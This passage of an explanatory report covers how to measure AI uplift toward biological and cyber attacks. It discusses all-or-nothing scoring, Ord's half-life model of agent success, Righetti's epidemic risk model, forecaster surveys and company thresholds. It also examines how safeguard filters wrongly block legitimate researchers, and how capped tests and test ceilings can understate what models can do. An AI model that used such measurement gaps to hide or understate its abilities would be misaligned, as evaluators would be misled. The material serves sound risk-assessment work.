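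A test of sums with ten-digit answers might mark an answer right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily for years while models still get almost every sum in a hundred-sum test wrong.

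Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, giving credit for nearly correct answers, and the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods. They produced apparent jumps in performance in image-recognition models by using stricter scoring.

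The jumps in the all-or-nothing score still matter, because an attack that needs every step harms its victims only when the attacker completes them all. Scoring each step can help people see a rise in completed attacks coming, but it doesn't make the rise less steep. It may also give little notice if one bottleneck accounts for most of the difficulty and a new tool suddenly removes it.

### Ord's constant failure rate

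In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to long tasks. He used METR's tests of AI agents on software tasks, which METR ranked by how long they take a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. If h is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success at a task of length t is

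0.5^(t/h).

This is the earlier chain of equal steps, divided into very many small steps. Ord called h a half-life because the chance of success falls with task length the way radioactivity falls with time.

The table shows what happens to an eight-hour task as the half-life repeatedly doubles.

| Half-life | Chance of finishing an eight-hour task | Expected successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
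| 30 minutes | 0.0015% | 0.0002 |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 2 hours | 6% | 0.6 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 2.5 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 5 |
| 16 hours | 71% | 7.1 |

Three doublings take the agent from almost certain failure to an even chance. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks that models can do reliably has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, three doublings take just over a year. A tester who gave an agent only eight-hour tasks would have little warning of the change. By adding ten-minute and one-hour tasks, the tester could measure the half-life long before the agent finished an eight-hour one.

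The model fits the early data only roughly. It predicts that the tasks an agent can do with an 80 per cent success rate are about a third as long as those it can do with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord noted that people's success fell more slowly with task length than his model implies, perhaps because they are better at correcting their mistakes. If AI agents become better at this too, forecasts from short tasks will underestimate their success at long ones.

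### From a measured step to a yearly risk

A step measurement doesn't show how many attacks to expect. Righetti's model, whose results have come up throughout, was an attempt to bridge that gap for epidemics caused by a lone attacker or a group of up to five. It multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the education and money to try
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as detection
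- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates the first four separately for three groups. An arrow in the table shows how he changes an estimate if AI systems become good coaches in laboratory work and planning. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
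|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

The last row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year today and 0.057 with the coaching. A fifth of them would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 per cent today and 1.1 per cent with coaching. Righetti's simulations, which draw each quantity from a range, give 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. Most epidemics in these simulations kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, and expected deaths are about 2,000 a year today and 14,000 with coaching.

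Here, weaker actors overtake stronger ones as a source of expected attacks once they have coaching, as Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts. The share from science graduates rises from 20 per cent today to 60 per cent with coaching, while the share from people with biology doctorates falls from 77 to 21 per cent.

Righetti defines both kinds of coaching by tests that someone could run. For laboratory work, a randomised trial would have to show that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who complete a key procedure within three months. For planning, expert judges would have to give graduates' AI-assisted plans an average of 7 out of 9, about twice what RAND's internet-only teams scored.

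Much of the sevenfold rise comes from assumptions that neither test would check. The table adds his changes one at a time, using the same central figures.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success doubles | 0.59% |
| Others' success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Twice as many people without PhDs try | 1.14% |

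The ten-point rise alone would triple the risk. The rest of the increase depends on how much AI would help everyone else and how many more people would be tempted to try. Righetti doesn't include help with planning as a separate change because he keeps the chance of getting past other obstacles the same. He reasons that the graduates who can do the laboratory work today are unusually capable, while those who could do it only with AI would be more ordinary and would need help with planning to have the same chance.

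### The weakest inputs

Righetti considers the evidence strongest for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would try and whether what they made would spread. He puts the yearly rate of attempts among biology PhDs at 0.03 to 3 per million, a hundredfold range that no laboratory trial can narrow.

His estimate of a 20 per cent chance that a release causes an epidemic combines three judgements: a 40 per cent chance that a suitable known design exists, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16 per cent, which he rounds up. When he and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether such a design exists, the answers formed two clusters, one high and one low. An average of these answers may not match any expert's view, and it could be far from the true figure whichever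 cluster is right.

The laboratory estimate is also very uncertain, but this uncertainty is easier to reduce. Some experts told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle with unfamiliar work, while others thought most novices could succeed. Trials can show who is closer. In the 2025 laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported, the internet group's success rate on the three central tasks was 1.4 percentage points higher than the AI group's. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from nine points worse with AI to six points better. The participants and tasks differed from those in Righetti's definition, but this is fair evidence that mid-2025 models raised success rates by less than ten points. The trial could not rule out that AI doubled the odds of success.

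Today's yearly risk could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, and the risk with coaching from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Because these ranges overlap heavily, the model is more useful for showing which measurements would matter than for determining how large the danger is.

### What forecasters expect

In its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

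| Estimate | Event | Baseline | With stronger AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker, 10,000 deaths or more | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 times |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| Median expert in the survey | Any human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their estimates, and he used results from the institute's survey to choose some of his inputs. The estimates are also for different events. The survey question covers more kinds of attacker, which raises the probability, but requires ten times as many deaths, which lowers it.

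Part of the survey's condition may already hold. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models outscored expert virologists on a test of this kind. But the laboratory trial that followed found no clear benefit to novices, so the written and physical tests suggested different levels of danger. The physical test is stronger evidence about novices in a laboratory because it is closer to what they would have to do.

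Forecasters who saw the trial's results responded in roughly that way. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the risk of an outbreak would be about twice as high. If the same relationship held for larger benefits, an elevenfold benefit would nearly triple the risk, which is close to what Righetti's figures imply for the science graduates alone.

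Leading indicators are also useful for testing forecasters. If the risk is 1.5 per cent a year, there is an 86 per cent chance that a decade will pass without such an epidemic, so nobody will soon learn whether that estimate was right. Forecasts of a trial's results can be checked within months, as happened when the experts overestimated novices' success. The general forecasters predicted that trial's results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did, which is some reason to give their views of the larger risk more weight.

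### Thresholds below proven danger

A company that tests a model has to decide beforehand which results will require action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has two levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training to create known biological threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. By September 2026, Anthropic was using a similar division, with CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

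OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools that people had in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next add up instead of becoming part of the baseline.

OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without proof that the system had reached the threshold. This makes sense because proof takes time and large trials. Researchers would need about 110 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 11 per cent. If the share were doubling every six months, a company that wanted a year's notice before the share reached 11 per cent would have to detect it at 2.75 per cent. That smaller rise would take about 1,300 people in each group to detect.

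Companies can partly avoid this problem by using easier tests to trigger warnings, such as written questions or single laboratory tasks, where more people succeed and small trials provide more information. But this leads to more false alarms, because progress on an easy step may never lead to success on the hard ones.

### The costs of acting early

Safeguards can also do harm by blocking legitimate users. Most people who ask an AI model detailed questions about viruses want to prevent or treat disease. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them plan an attack. A filter that stops nine of the ten, and wrongly stops 1 per cent of everyone else, would block about 10,000 legitimate users. Each may lose only an afternoon's work, but some of that work could be on a vaccine.

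Righetti values the additional deaths from AI coaching at about $100 billion a year. If a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model offers such coaching, and safeguards would prevent half the harm, they are worth roughly $5 billion a year. Society should accept them if they cost less than that in lost research and inconvenience. His range for the harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the break-even cost between $0.5 billion and $50 billion a year, so people who agree about the test results could still reasonably disagree about the safeguards.

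The danger of waiting for proof is easy to overlook. On Righetti's central estimate, each month that a model past the threshold goes without safeguards adds about 1,000 expected deaths. In nearly all such months nobody would die, so the delay would seem harmless.

The easier a decision is to reverse, the less evidence it should also require. A company can loosen a filter on its own service if later trials are reassuring, and can give verified scientists fuller access in the meantime. But it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Weak evidence of danger may therefore justify a temporary filter, or a delay in releasing a model's weights, even if it couldn't justify the permanent ban on open models that ITIF opposed.

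Righetti recommends this kind of targeted response. He points out that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would be grave but would still have to compete with other public health priorities. He compares AI safeguards to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars.

### When an indicator reassures falsely

A test can mislead people as badly as an empty record of incidents if its scores stop rising while the danger grows. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a stronger model couldn't score higher on them. Anyone who saw the scores level off might think progress had stopped. AISI reports this ceiling and is building harder tests.

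The token limit also gives false reassurance. AISI keeps it low to compare models from different years, and acknowledges that this understates what the newest ones can do. An attacker with more money wouldn't have to keep to the limit. Testers therefore need two figures, one measured under fixed conditions to show the trend and another measured with every advantage a determined attacker might have.

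Tests of single tasks can mislead in either direction. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular says that tests of single tasks therefore underestimate the risk, but if a model can't combine its skills, its scores on single tasks overstate the danger. Testers would underestimate the danger if they saw the model fail at a long attack and assumed that it lacked the skills, because a better program for managing its work, or a person who stepped in when it got stuck, might be enough to complete the attack.

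The most serious omission is usually the step that nobody can safely test. Researchers can measure written answers cheaply and harmless laboratory tasks at some expense, but they can't safely test whether a dangerous organism would spread among people. If that step is the bottleneck, as Montague believes, every indicator could rise for years while the danger stayed low. If somebody then published the missing information, the danger could rise sharply without any change in the indicators.

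A company can also treat a threshold as a boundary between safe and unsafe. A model that raises science graduates' success by nine points would fall just short of Righetti's ten-point threshold but would create nearly as much risk as one that met it. Publishing the measured effect and its range along with the verdict would make such a small difference harder to miss. Results also go out of date quickly. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network. By May, a newer version with the same name had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.
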